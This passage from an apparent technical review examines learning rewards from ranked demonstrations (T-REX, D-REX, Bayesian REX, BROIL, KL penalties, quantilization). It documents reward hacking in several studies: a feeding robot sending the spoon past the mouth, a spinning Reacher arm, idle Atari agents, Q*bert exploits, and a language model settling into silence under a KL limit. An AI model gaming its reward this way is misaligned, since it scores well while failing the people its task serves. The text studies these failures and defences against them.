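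With the equal-weight reward, the agent chooses A by a narrow margin. If the robot could reach a leg speed of 14 while staying in place, that behavior would score 7 and the agent would choose it over A. Whether a partly wrong reward does harm can therefore depend on what the robot can physically do, which the ranking doesn't show.

One different demonstration would help more than many similar ones. Suppose the robot also makes an attempt that scores (1, 4), moving its legs fast without getting far, and this attempt is ranked below the (2, 2) attempt. The leg-speed reward gets the order wrong, scoring the two attempts 4 and 2, and so does the equal-weight reward, which scores them 2.5 and 2. Only rewards that weight distance more than twice as heavily as leg speed still fit the rankings. D-REX could produce such an attempt if random actions made the robot thrash its legs without moving forward,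 but the method doesn't guarantee this.

### Limits on how bad the demonstrators are

Another way to narrow down the reward is to use information about how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible reward set for this case as all rewards under which the demonstrator's shortfall lies in a known range, from *L* to *U*. As with an optimal demonstrator, even perfect knowledge of the policy usually leaves many rewards in the set. But if *L* is above zero, the set excludes the all-zero reward, because no policy can fall short under it.

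In the robot example, suppose the third attempt is known to be within 7 points of the best possible, and that A and B are the only alternatives. Under the leg-speed reward, B beats the third attempt by 9 points, so this reward is not feasible. The distance and equal-weights rewards remain feasible because the third attempt falls short of the best by 7 points under the first and 3.5 under the second. Unlike a ranking of the three attempts, the 7-point bound limits how highly the learned reward can score behavior that nobody demonstrated.

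Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is large. Instead of computing the whole set, they propose grading each candidate reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under it. These grades can be used to check a proposed reward against the demonstrations, but not to choose between rewards that are equally compatible with them.

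Using several demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards further. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can shrink the set significantly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. They set an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set as long as no limit is too low.

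Kim and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough to make the remaining rewards nearly correct, meaning that the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under all of them. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators has a low limit and behaves almost like the optimal policy. The second is that the demonstrators together rule out all the seriously wrong rewards, which can hold even if every demonstrator is poor.

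The test of the second case used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that transport the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method that pooled the same demonstrations, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

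Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse.

They also construct a case where a T-REX-style fit goes wrong even though the data include a perfect demonstrator. The first of three actions has a true reward of 1, and the other two have 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two mediocre ones usually take the second and occasionally the first, and a fourth always takes the third. The comparisons rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth, but not against one another. If the learned rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, the best fit puts all the reward on the second action, because the preferred demonstrator usually takes that action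 in two of the three comparisons, and an agent trained on this fit would get no true reward.

A complete ranking would also place the perfect demonstrator above the two mediocre ones. If the mediocre demonstrators take the first action 5% of the time, adding those two comparisons to the same calculation moves the entire reward to the correct action. The example is therefore better evidence against incomplete rankings than against ranking in general.

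The feasible-set approach requires a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are often unknown and suggest tuning them. Setting a limit too low can exclude the true reward, while setting it too high rules out very few rewards. A single poor demonstrator's large shortfall helps satisfy the condition in the D-REX theorem, but here it constrains the reward only weakly.

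### Assumptions about the reward instead of the demonstrator

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward belongs to a limited class and allows the demonstrator to behave in any way, whereas theories of imitation often assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class. The paper studies one-step tasks such as answering a question, where many answers may be correct. Describing what makes a mathematical solution correct can be much simpler than predicting which of the millions of correct solutions a particular student would write.

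Under this assumption, fitting the demonstrator's choices by maximum likelihood, as behavioral cloning does, can fail to produce good answers to new questions. Joshi and colleagues give a different algorithm, similar to Syed and Schapire's, that comes close to the demonstrator's average reward without copying the distribution of answers. Its loss shrinks in proportion to log|𝓡|/*m* when the demonstrator is optimal, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards and *m* is the number of demonstrations. The loss shrinks more slowly when the demonstrator is suboptimal, at a rate that depends on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

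Taken literally, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Joshi and colleagues note that for a reward network with 32-bit parameters, log|𝓡| can be as large as 32 times the number of parameters. With a million parameters, reducing log|𝓡|/*m* to 0.1 could take 320 million demonstrations, compared with the 12 that T-REX used for each Atari game.

The guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but it does not require an accurate reward for unfamiliar behavior. To guarantee that the learner does better than the demonstrator, the D-REX theorem requires a bound on the reward error in states that no demonstration reached.

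## What goes wrong when the learned reward is optimized?

An agent trained on a learned reward searches for the behavior that scores highest, even if no demonstration contains it. If the learned reward is too high for some behavior outside the demonstrations, the agent tends to find that behavior. The result is reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high learned reward but a low true reward.

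A learned reward can predict the ranking of new trajectories well but still produce a poor policy when an agent optimizes it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) study this problem, which they call reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Daniel Brown, the lead author of the T-REX and D-REX papers, is a coauthor.

### A test with correct rankings and plenty of data

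The main experiments use three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In another task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm.

Tien and colleagues created the trajectories by adding noise to a policy, as D-REX does, but made the learning problem easier in two ways. They used an expert policy trained on the true reward, so the best trajectories showed the task done well. They also ranked the trajectories by true return instead of by the amount of noise, so the ranking contained no mistakes. Six noise levels gave 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs, compared with T-REX's 66 pairs for each Atari game.

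The reward network received measurements, such as the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, instead of images. These measurements included all the information needed to work out the true reward. The researchers trained the network with the same loss as T-REX and tested it on 1,770 pairs formed from 60 new trajectories. They then froze the reward and trained a policy on it for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward. The policy results are averages over three training runs.

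| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On Reacher, the reward network misordered only about 60 of the 1,770 new pairs of trajectories, yet the policy trained on its reward failed nine times out of ten. The pairs tested the network only on trajectories from the noisy expert, and the trained policy didn't behave like any of those trajectories.

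More data helped on one task, feeding, where the robot's success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching robot's success rate never exceeded 1.3%. On Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% between the smallest and largest datasets, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### Could the training algorithm be at fault?

Reinforcement learning often fails to find the behavior that a reward favors, so a poor policy does not prove that the reward is wrong. To tell the two problems apart, Tien and colleagues trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored each policy under both rewards.

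| Task | Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned return, policy trained on true reward | True return, policy trained on learned reward | True return, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

On all three tasks, the trained policy earned more of the learned reward than the competent policy did, so poor optimization does not explain its failure. A better algorithm might find behavior that scores even higher, but the learned reward would not lead it to the competent policy.

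The result was different for HalfCheetah, the running robot from the T-REX and D-REX experiments. With 52,326 comparisons, the competent policy scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on that reward scored only 191. The learned reward correctly ranked the competent policy higher, but the optimization failed to find a policy that scored as well, so more careful training might have fixed the problem. With 780 comparisons, however, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under it than the competent policy did, 1,608 to 1,101, although its true return was less than half that of the competent policy.

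The study attributes the better results on HalfCheetah to its simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The network received that speed as an input. T-REX also did well on HalfCheetah, but that success may not carry over to tasks where a good attempt depends on several things.

### How the feeding robot learned to miss the mouth

Most of the recorded feeding attempts brought the spoon toward the face from the front. Let *x* be the spoon's position along this direction, with 0 at the mouth, negative values in front of the face and positive values toward the back of the head. One part of the true reward depends on the distance to the mouth, so it behaves like −|*x*|, but the network learned something closer to *x*.

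When the spoon is in front of the face, *x* and −|*x*| are equal. Both are −10 when the spoon is 10 cm short of the mouth, and both rise to 0 as it arrives. Comparisons between attempts from the front therefore cannot be used to distinguish them. When the spoon is 10 cm past the mouth, −|*x*| falls back to −10, but *x* is +10, which is higher than its value when the spoon is at the mouth. The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon toward the back of the head and even behind it.

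Tien and colleagues confirmed the error by measuring how the learned reward responds to a small change in each input. The response to the spoon's position was positive and nearly constant. With a correct reward, it would have turned negative once the spoon passed the mouth. The mistake resembles the one in the earlier example, where the robot's distance and leg speed matched in every demonstration, except that here the network used a relevant quantity in the wrong way.

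On Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward network had correctly ranked an arm that only folds below one that reaches the target, so the high learned reward must have come from the spinning. In the training data, joint speeds were slightly higher on average in states with a high true reward, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed.

A small error of this kind does little harm until the agent moves far outside the range of behavior in the recordings. Suppose the learned reward includes 0.01 times the joint speed, and speeds in the recordings stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 to the reward at each step, which would rarely change the order of two trajectories. But an arm that spins at a speed of 200 gains 2 points per step, perhaps more than it could gain by reaching the target.

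The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while rotating the last section of its arm. The true reward is given only when the tool touches the skin near the itch, at a new spot each time, without pressing too hard. The network seems to have relied instead on simpler features that correlated with success throughout a trajectory. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, but adding such an input requires knowing in advance which event matters.

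The training data for all three tasks included expert trajectories with no added noise. The study did not train an imitator on these, but one would probably have succeeded far more often than 10% of the time on Reacher or 1% on scratching. Optimizing the learned reward led the agent away from good behavior that was already in the training data.

### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the size of the network, the quality of the labels and the information available to the reward.

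Irrelevant inputs to the reward network made the policy considerably worse on Reacher. The true reward depends on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the force the arm uses, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds. The policy improved as the researchers removed more of these inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, whose main error involved a relevant input.

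Larger networks did not reliably improve performance. With the largest dataset, performance on the feeding task rose steadily with network size. On Reacher, with the same amount of data, it rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. Larger networks also did worse on the small datasets.

To see why, the study compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best. On states from the training data, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's (0.210 compared with 0.233). On the unfamiliar states that the trained policy visited, the larger network's reward was farther away (0.707 compared with 0.598).

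Errors in the labels had a similar effect. In one test, a simulated judge compared pairs of trajectories and picked the better one with a probability that rose with the difference in return. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of error, so the training loss should handle it well. The judge disagreed with the true ranking on fewer than 3% of pairs. The learned reward still ranked new pairs accurately, but the policies trained on it were much worse.

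Validation accuracy was also a poor way to choose a reward. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. In another test, the judge made no mistakes but skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor. Accuracy was at least as high as with complete labels, yet the policies were far worse. Comparisons between two poor trajectories are apparently important for learning a useful reward.

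These results seem less encouraging than the T-REX experiments, in which performance on Hopper held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Hopper's true reward is mostly for moving forward without falling, so fewer misleading rewards may have fit the ranking. The two studies also tested different kinds of error on different tasks.

Hiding relevant information from the reward network caused one of the largest failures. When the network could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so this information was necessary only for learning the reward.

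With the food visible, the learned reward in this comparison led to a success rate of 97.3%, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment. The comparison probably used a larger reward network. Misidentification on the feeding task was therefore avoidable, but a user could not have determined from the accuracy figures which settings avoided it.

T-REX's reward for Seaquest has a similar gap, because Brown and colleagues masked the oxygen meter.

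### How far the agent moved from the training data

Tien and colleagues also measured distribution shift, the difference between the states the reward was trained on and those the optimized policy visits. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of states and actions apart and used its outputs to estimate the sum of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions. KL divergence is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

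| Problem added | Task | Shift without the problem | Shift with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs | Itch scratching | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Random labeling errors | Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Random labeling errors | Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Random labeling errors | Feeding, with irrelevant inputs | 4.7 | 13.2 |
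| Random labeling errors | Feeding, without irrelevant inputs | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Food hidden from the reward | Feeding | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| No input that reports a scratch | Itch scratching | 8.6 | 15.6 |

The shift increased in six of the eight comparisons, by far the most with hidden food. This general pattern supports the study's explanation that optimizing a wrong reward leads the agent to states where the reward's errors are large. However, the shift alone is an unreliable sign of trouble, because it did not increase in two comparisons and some of the changes were small.

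A large distribution shift would be even harder to interpret for T-REX. Tien and colleagues had expert trajectories in their data, so an agent could succeed while staying close to the states in that data. T-REX starts from poor attempts, and an agent that does much better than all of them has to visit states they did not contain. A large shift could therefore come from either successful improvement or reward hacking.

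### Similar failures in the original experiments

The T-REX and D-REX papers describe several smaller failures that fit this account. In one, D-REX agents sat at the start screen collecting reward. The ranked runs contained little evidence that this behavior should score low, because they came from a policy that played the game with varying amounts of noise.

Brown and colleagues' solution was to rank recordings of an idle player last. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of the task and that doing nothing might be the best choice in an extremely risky situation. D-REX needs no human judgment to produce its ranking, but for this correction people had to watch the optimized agents, judge their behavior to be bad and change the ranking.

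In Pong, the T-REX reward favored long games that ended without a clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations, which were all losses, the best by 6 points. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Losses with better scores therefore had more points played, which could have led T-REX to reward long games.

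Among losing players, a longer game usually means a better player. A 21–15 loss lasts 36 points and a 21–5 loss lasts only 26, but a 21–5 win also lasts 26. Game length rises with skill until the two sides are level, then falls. Similarly, the feeding robot's *x* agreed with the true reward only as far as the mouth. A network trained only on losses has no examples of the decline. The T-REX agent averaged −2, better than every demonstration but just short of an even game.

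D-REX did worse than its demonstrations on Pong, with an average score of −9.5 compared with their 3.7. The D-REX paper does not explain why. Its images of what influenced the reward network show that the network responded to the ball and paddles, but also to visual artifacts outside the playing field. This could be an example of irrelevant inputs affecting the reward, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether removing them would help.

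Inspecting a learned reward on recorded games can miss problems that appear when an agent is trained on it, as happened with the game Hero. The screen with the lowest learned reward showed the player setting off a bomb that killed the character instead of breaking a wall, which is sensible to penalize. The agent trained on this reward still scored zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that poor extrapolation and the game's complexity caused the failure.

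### When the agent exploits the game instead

In Q\*bert, the T-REX agent found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily, an enemy character, into jumping off the edge of the playing area. The D-REX agent exploited a loophole that allows nearly infinite points, which may be the same trick.

Both agents earned very high game scores, which are the true reward in these experiments, so they did not sacrifice the true reward to earn more of the learned one, as the spinning Reacher arm did. They also did what the demonstrator wanted, if that was only a high score. If the demonstrator instead wanted to play through the levels as the designers intended, the flaw lies in the game's scoring rules, which made the score a poor measure of success before any learning took place.

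The learned reward may also have contributed little to the discovery. T-REX's reward extrapolated poorly on this game. The survival baseline scored over 20 times as high as the best demonstration, which suggests that it found a similar trick without any demonstrations.

The behavior that the agent discovered in Q\*bert happened to score well on both measures, while the one in the feeding task scored well on one and badly on the other. The ranking could not distinguish these cases in advance because nobody had judged anything like either behavior.

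### Rewards that stay frozen

T-REX and D-REX never update the reward once the agent starts training. Ibarz and colleagues, whose method normally adds new comparisons as the agent learns, found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward. Judges can then no longer mark down an exploit when it appears in a clip, so the agent can keep using it for the rest of training.

Adding new comparisons did not always solve the problem. When Ibarz and colleagues trained their Private Eye agent further on comparisons, it became much worse than an agent that only imitated the expert, unless they also labeled clips from the expert's demonstrations as better than the agent's early clips. Tien and colleagues added comparisons with the current policy's behavior over 50 rounds of training, but their policies still performed poorly.

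Learning a reward from a fixed set of recordings can cause problems even on very simple tasks. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024; a different group from the one behind SSRR) studies this with six tasks in a small grid world. In three of them, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stays in place.

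In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a reliable sign that the agent has arrived. A network can therefore fit the ranking by rewarding calm water. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by stopping anywhere.

The other three tasks use misleading positions or colors. In one, the agent has to fetch a key. Most keys in the training data are yellow and most other objects are not, but in the test, keys and other objects can be any color. A reward for picking up yellow things would fit most of the training data and fail in the test.

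Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring attempts to a tenth of each dataset to represent settings where failure is too costly to record often. They generated the attempts with an almost random policy, an expert policy and one in between, then compared several ways of learning the reward. The standard approach used 300 randomly chosen comparisons on four tasks and 600 on the two harder ones.

Results varied greatly between training runs. On the water task with a row of lava squares to avoid, the standard approach earned an average of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Some runs learned the intended goal, while others learned the misleading one. In a separate test, 6 of 25 runs failed. Some runs still failed when Chen and colleagues gave the standard approach 900 comparisons.

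The Atari results for T-REX and D-REX report the best of three runs, which would almost completely hide a failure rate of about one in four. With 6 failures in 25, the chance that at least one of three runs fails is about 56%, but the chance that all three fail is only about 1.4%. These tasks were designed to be misleading, so the rate may be lower elsewhere, but the published Atari tables can't be used to check whether it is lower there.

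Early training often improves true performance, because good behavior also earns a high learned reward, but further training can reverse the gain. Suppose 89.9% of a policy's attempts are mediocre, 10% are good and 0.1% exploit an error in the learned reward. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. As in the earlier language-model example, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(β × learned reward) and rescales, so a larger β means stronger optimization. The average true reward rises from 0.10 before training to 0.48 at β = 3, then falls to −0.19 at β = 5. The average learned reward rises throughout, from 0.10 to 0.85 to 1.56, so the decline can't be detected from it. The T-REX and D-REX papers report Atari scores only for the final policies, after 50 million frames of training, so these scores don't show whether the agents that failed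 on Hero and Pong had played better earlier.

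## Can a wrong reward be detected or its damage limited?

The learned reward does not show when an agent is exploiting it, so detecting exploitation requires another signal. One option is to keep many rewards that fit the ranking instead of one. Bayesian REX, the 2020 successor to T-REX by Brown and colleagues, does this. If the rewards give conflicting evaluations of a policy, the ranking is not enough to determine whether the policy is good.

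### Keeping many rewards that fit the ranking

Bayesian REX has four steps:

1. Learn features. A network learns to summarize each Atari screen in 64 numbers, φ(*s*). It trains on the T-REX ranking loss and on tasks that need no ranking, such as reconstructing the screen, predicting which action came between two screens and estimating how far apart in time they are.
2. Freeze the features. Every candidate reward is now a weighted sum, *w* · φ(*s*), and only the 64 weights can change.
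3. Sample the weights. Starting from random weights, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that makes the ranking more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. If a change makes the ranking, say, half as probable, it accepts the change half the time. Over a long run, weights appear in the sample in proportion to how well they explain the ranking.
4. Compute a lower bound. The user runs a policy 100 times, averages its feature totals and multiplies them by each sampled *w*, which gives the policy's return under every sampled reward. The bound is the 5th percentile of these returns.

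Freezing the features makes the sampling fast, because the algorithm adds up each demonstration's features only once. With 66 comparisons, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, and each of these takes over ten hours on Atari.

The approach worked well on small grid worlds where the true reward was a weighted sum of four known features. With 10 ranked random walks, its policy fell short of the optimal one by 0.026 on average, and with two walks by 1.796. Standard Bayesian IRL, which assumes a competent demonstrator, fell short by 2.791 with the same 10 walks.

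Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations per Atari game as T-REX. They trained one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the single most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
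| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

Both agents beat the best demonstration in every game. But the test used only the five games on which T-REX's reward had extrapolated accurately, leaving out Hero and Pong, where T-REX did badly. The gains over T-REX may also have little to do with sampling, because Bayesian REX drops the sigmoid that T-REX applies to its rewards and trains its network on additional tasks. These agents were trained without the lower bound.

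### Which bad policies did the bound expose?

To test the bound, Brown and colleagues took four policies from different stages of training on the true reward and added one that never acts. In some games the idle policy survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, collecting any small positive reward at every step. The table compares the idle policy, which scored zero in all five games, with the most trained of the four. The predicted returns have no fixed unit, so they are comparable only within a game.

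| Game | Trained policy, average | Trained policy, bound | Idle policy, average | Idle policy, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

Idling had a higher average return than trained play under the sampled rewards in three games. The bound corrected the order in Beam Rider and Breakout but not in Seaquest, where it was over 30 times higher for idling. Almost all the sampled Seaquest rewards gave idling a high return. The bound measures disagreement among the samples, so it can't detect a mistake they share.

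The bound can also lead a user to discard the best policy. In Breakout, the agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, about ten times as much as the best of the four partly trained policies, but its bound was −370.2, the lowest of all. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because no demonstration scored more than 32 or reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking could not rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit.

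The length of a game also distorted the results. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in eight deliberately different ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting earned no points but had a bound of 39.0, second only to good play at 89.2. Shooting only two columns of aliens earned 315 points but had a bound of 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the bound for hiding was 13.8, just below the 15.0 for shooting two columns.

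One test used an agent that had learned by itself to exploit the reward from an earlier version of Bayesian REX. In Beam Rider, this agent moved quickly left and right to stay between two enemy firing lanes, surviving for a long time but scoring almost nothing. The final version's bound for this agent was lower than its bounds for two competent policies. But the agent had not been trained against the final version's reward samples, and an agent that was might find behavior that most of them overrate.

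Brown and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, which used the spread of predictions from five separately trained T-REX networks. In all five games, including Seaquest, the resulting bound was lower for the idle policy than for any of the four partly trained policies. However, in Beam Rider and Breakout it was also lower for the best of those four than for the worst, so the method seems to have penalized skilled play as well.

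Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling mixes rapidly, meaning that it doesn't get stuck in one region of the plausible weights. The condition on features is especially hard to check. Every sampled reward is a weighted combination of the same 64 features. If none of them records how much oxygen a submarine has left, no sampled reward accounts for it, and the agreement among samples looks like certainty. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

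### Training for a better worst case

A learner can use the disagreement during training instead of checking for it afterward. In the earlier example, the robot's three demonstrations each had equal distance and leg speed, so all three weightings fit the ranking. If the weightings are equally likely, behavior A, which covers a distance of 10, scores 6.5 on average and 3 at worst. Behavior B, which moves the legs without going anywhere, scores 6 on average and 0 at worst. The best demonstration scores 3 under all three weightings. A cautious learner can therefore choose A and do at least as well as the best demonstration, provided the true reward is one of the three.

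Here the average also favors A. But if the robot could move its legs at a speed of 14, B would average 7, and a learner that considered only the average would choose B, even though B's worst case would still be 0.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduces BROIL, a method that lets the user decide how much the worst case counts. It maximizes

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return in the worst tail.

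The tail might be the 5% of sampled rewards under which the policy does worst, and the policy's average performance under those rewards is called the conditional value at risk. If the tail in the robot example is the single worst reward, A scores 3 + 3.5λ and the faster version of B scores 7λ, so the learner chooses A whenever λ is below about 0.86.

The original BROIL works only for tasks with a limited set of states and known rules for moving between them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended it to continuous tasks with PG-BROIL. This method runs the current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward and picks out the tail of rewards under which the policy scores worst. It then updates the policy with extra weight on those rewards. At λ = 0.8 with a 5% tail, a reward in the tail counts six times as much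 as one outside it.

In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of a gray border. Bayesian REX sampled possible rewards using three comparisons between human demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces of trash on average. Behavioral cloning, the best of the five alternatives, collected 3.4, and an agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards collected 1.6. The single best-fitting reward included a small bonus for being in the white area, and Javed and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on that reward mostly stayed there to collect the bonus. Many of the sampled rewards penalized being in the white area, so PG-BROIL could not rely on staying there.

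Another test used a robot arm, with one region that none of the demonstrations entered. The sampled weights for this region ranged from −1 to +1, with a positive average. An agent trained on the average reward spent 13.5 of its 200 steps there, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL. Both spent a similar amount of time at the target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and no alternative scored above 1.7.

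These results depend on two or three hand-picked features. The arm could be uncertain about the region only because "inside the region" was one of its features. For the trash robot and Boxing, the paper reports the value of λ that worked best, which a user could not identify without the true reward. The best values were 0.8 and 0.3, so there is no obvious default.

Caution also has drawbacks. In a navigation test, robots trained with a low λ took a longer route around ground that was probably harmless. Setting λ to 0 made training unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the one trained with λ at 0.2, both on average and in the worst tail of outcomes.

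### Keeping the agent close to the demonstrator

Another approach limits how far the agent can depart from human behavior, whatever the learned reward. The usual method starts with a clone of the demonstrator and subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant κ times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the clone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. That policy reweights the clone's behaviors by the formula from the earlier examples of over-optimization, with β equal to 1/κ.

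*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result of KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update, with the clone as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A behavior that the clone never produces keeps a probability of zero however high its learned reward, which rules out new improvements as well as new exploits.

Exploits that the clone rarely produces can still become common. In the earlier example, 10% of a policy's attempts are good and 0.1% exploit an error in the reward. No choice of κ raises the average true reward above about 0.49 in that case.

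Quantilization imposes a stricter limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. A quantilizer ranks the clone's possible behaviors by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it could run the clone 1,000 times in a simulator and choose at random among the 10 attempts with the highest learned reward.

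The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the original probability of each behavior above the cutoff by *q*, so no behavior can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the clone. The KL penalty limits only an average, so it can allow one rare behavior to become hundreds of times as likely.

The table shows both limits applied to the example, with κ set so that the two policies have the same KL divergence from the clone, about 2.3.

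| Policy | Good attempts | Exploits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| KL penalty | 61% | 26% | 0.35 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |

The advantage depends on choosing *q* well, because at *q* = 0.001 the quantilizer would select only exploits. The limit also has to apply to whole attempts rather than to each step. If a quantilizer picked from the better half of the clone's actions at each of 100 steps, a particular sequence of actions could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the clone.

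*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A clone of a poor demonstrator may not be safe enough to serve as one. If one attempt in a thousand causes a loss of 1,000 points, the clone loses an average of 1 point per attempt from such damage, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 built on that clone could lose an average of 10.

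Both limits remove much of T-REX's appeal. The T-REX agent scored 221 in Breakout after learning from players who never scored more than 32. A clone of those players would almost never score 221, so selecting its best attempts would not reach that score either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limiting the amount of optimization to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts all of an agent's planning.

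### When closeness to a clone is not enough

Penalizing differences from a clone is meant to keep the agent close to the demonstrator, but the clone only predicts what the demonstrator would do. Suppose a careful driver never leaves the road, while the clone gives leaving it a 1% chance because the recordings don't rule it out. An agent that leaves the road 1% of the time then incurs no penalty for it.

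*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that more data may not solve this. It analyzes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation might be that the demonstrator behaves as recorded until some new event, then does whatever maximizes the learned reward. Recordings made before the event cannot count against this explanation, because it makes the same predictions as the correct one.

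The ideal imitator therefore never discards this explanation. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the explanation's weight stays at least about one millionth of the correct one's. An agent that adopts the switched behavior incurs a one-time KL penalty of at most about 14 (20 × ln 2), however long the task is. More recordings help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

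No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. They limited the total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of the permitted divergence at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing that pattern added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10, it did this only some of the time.

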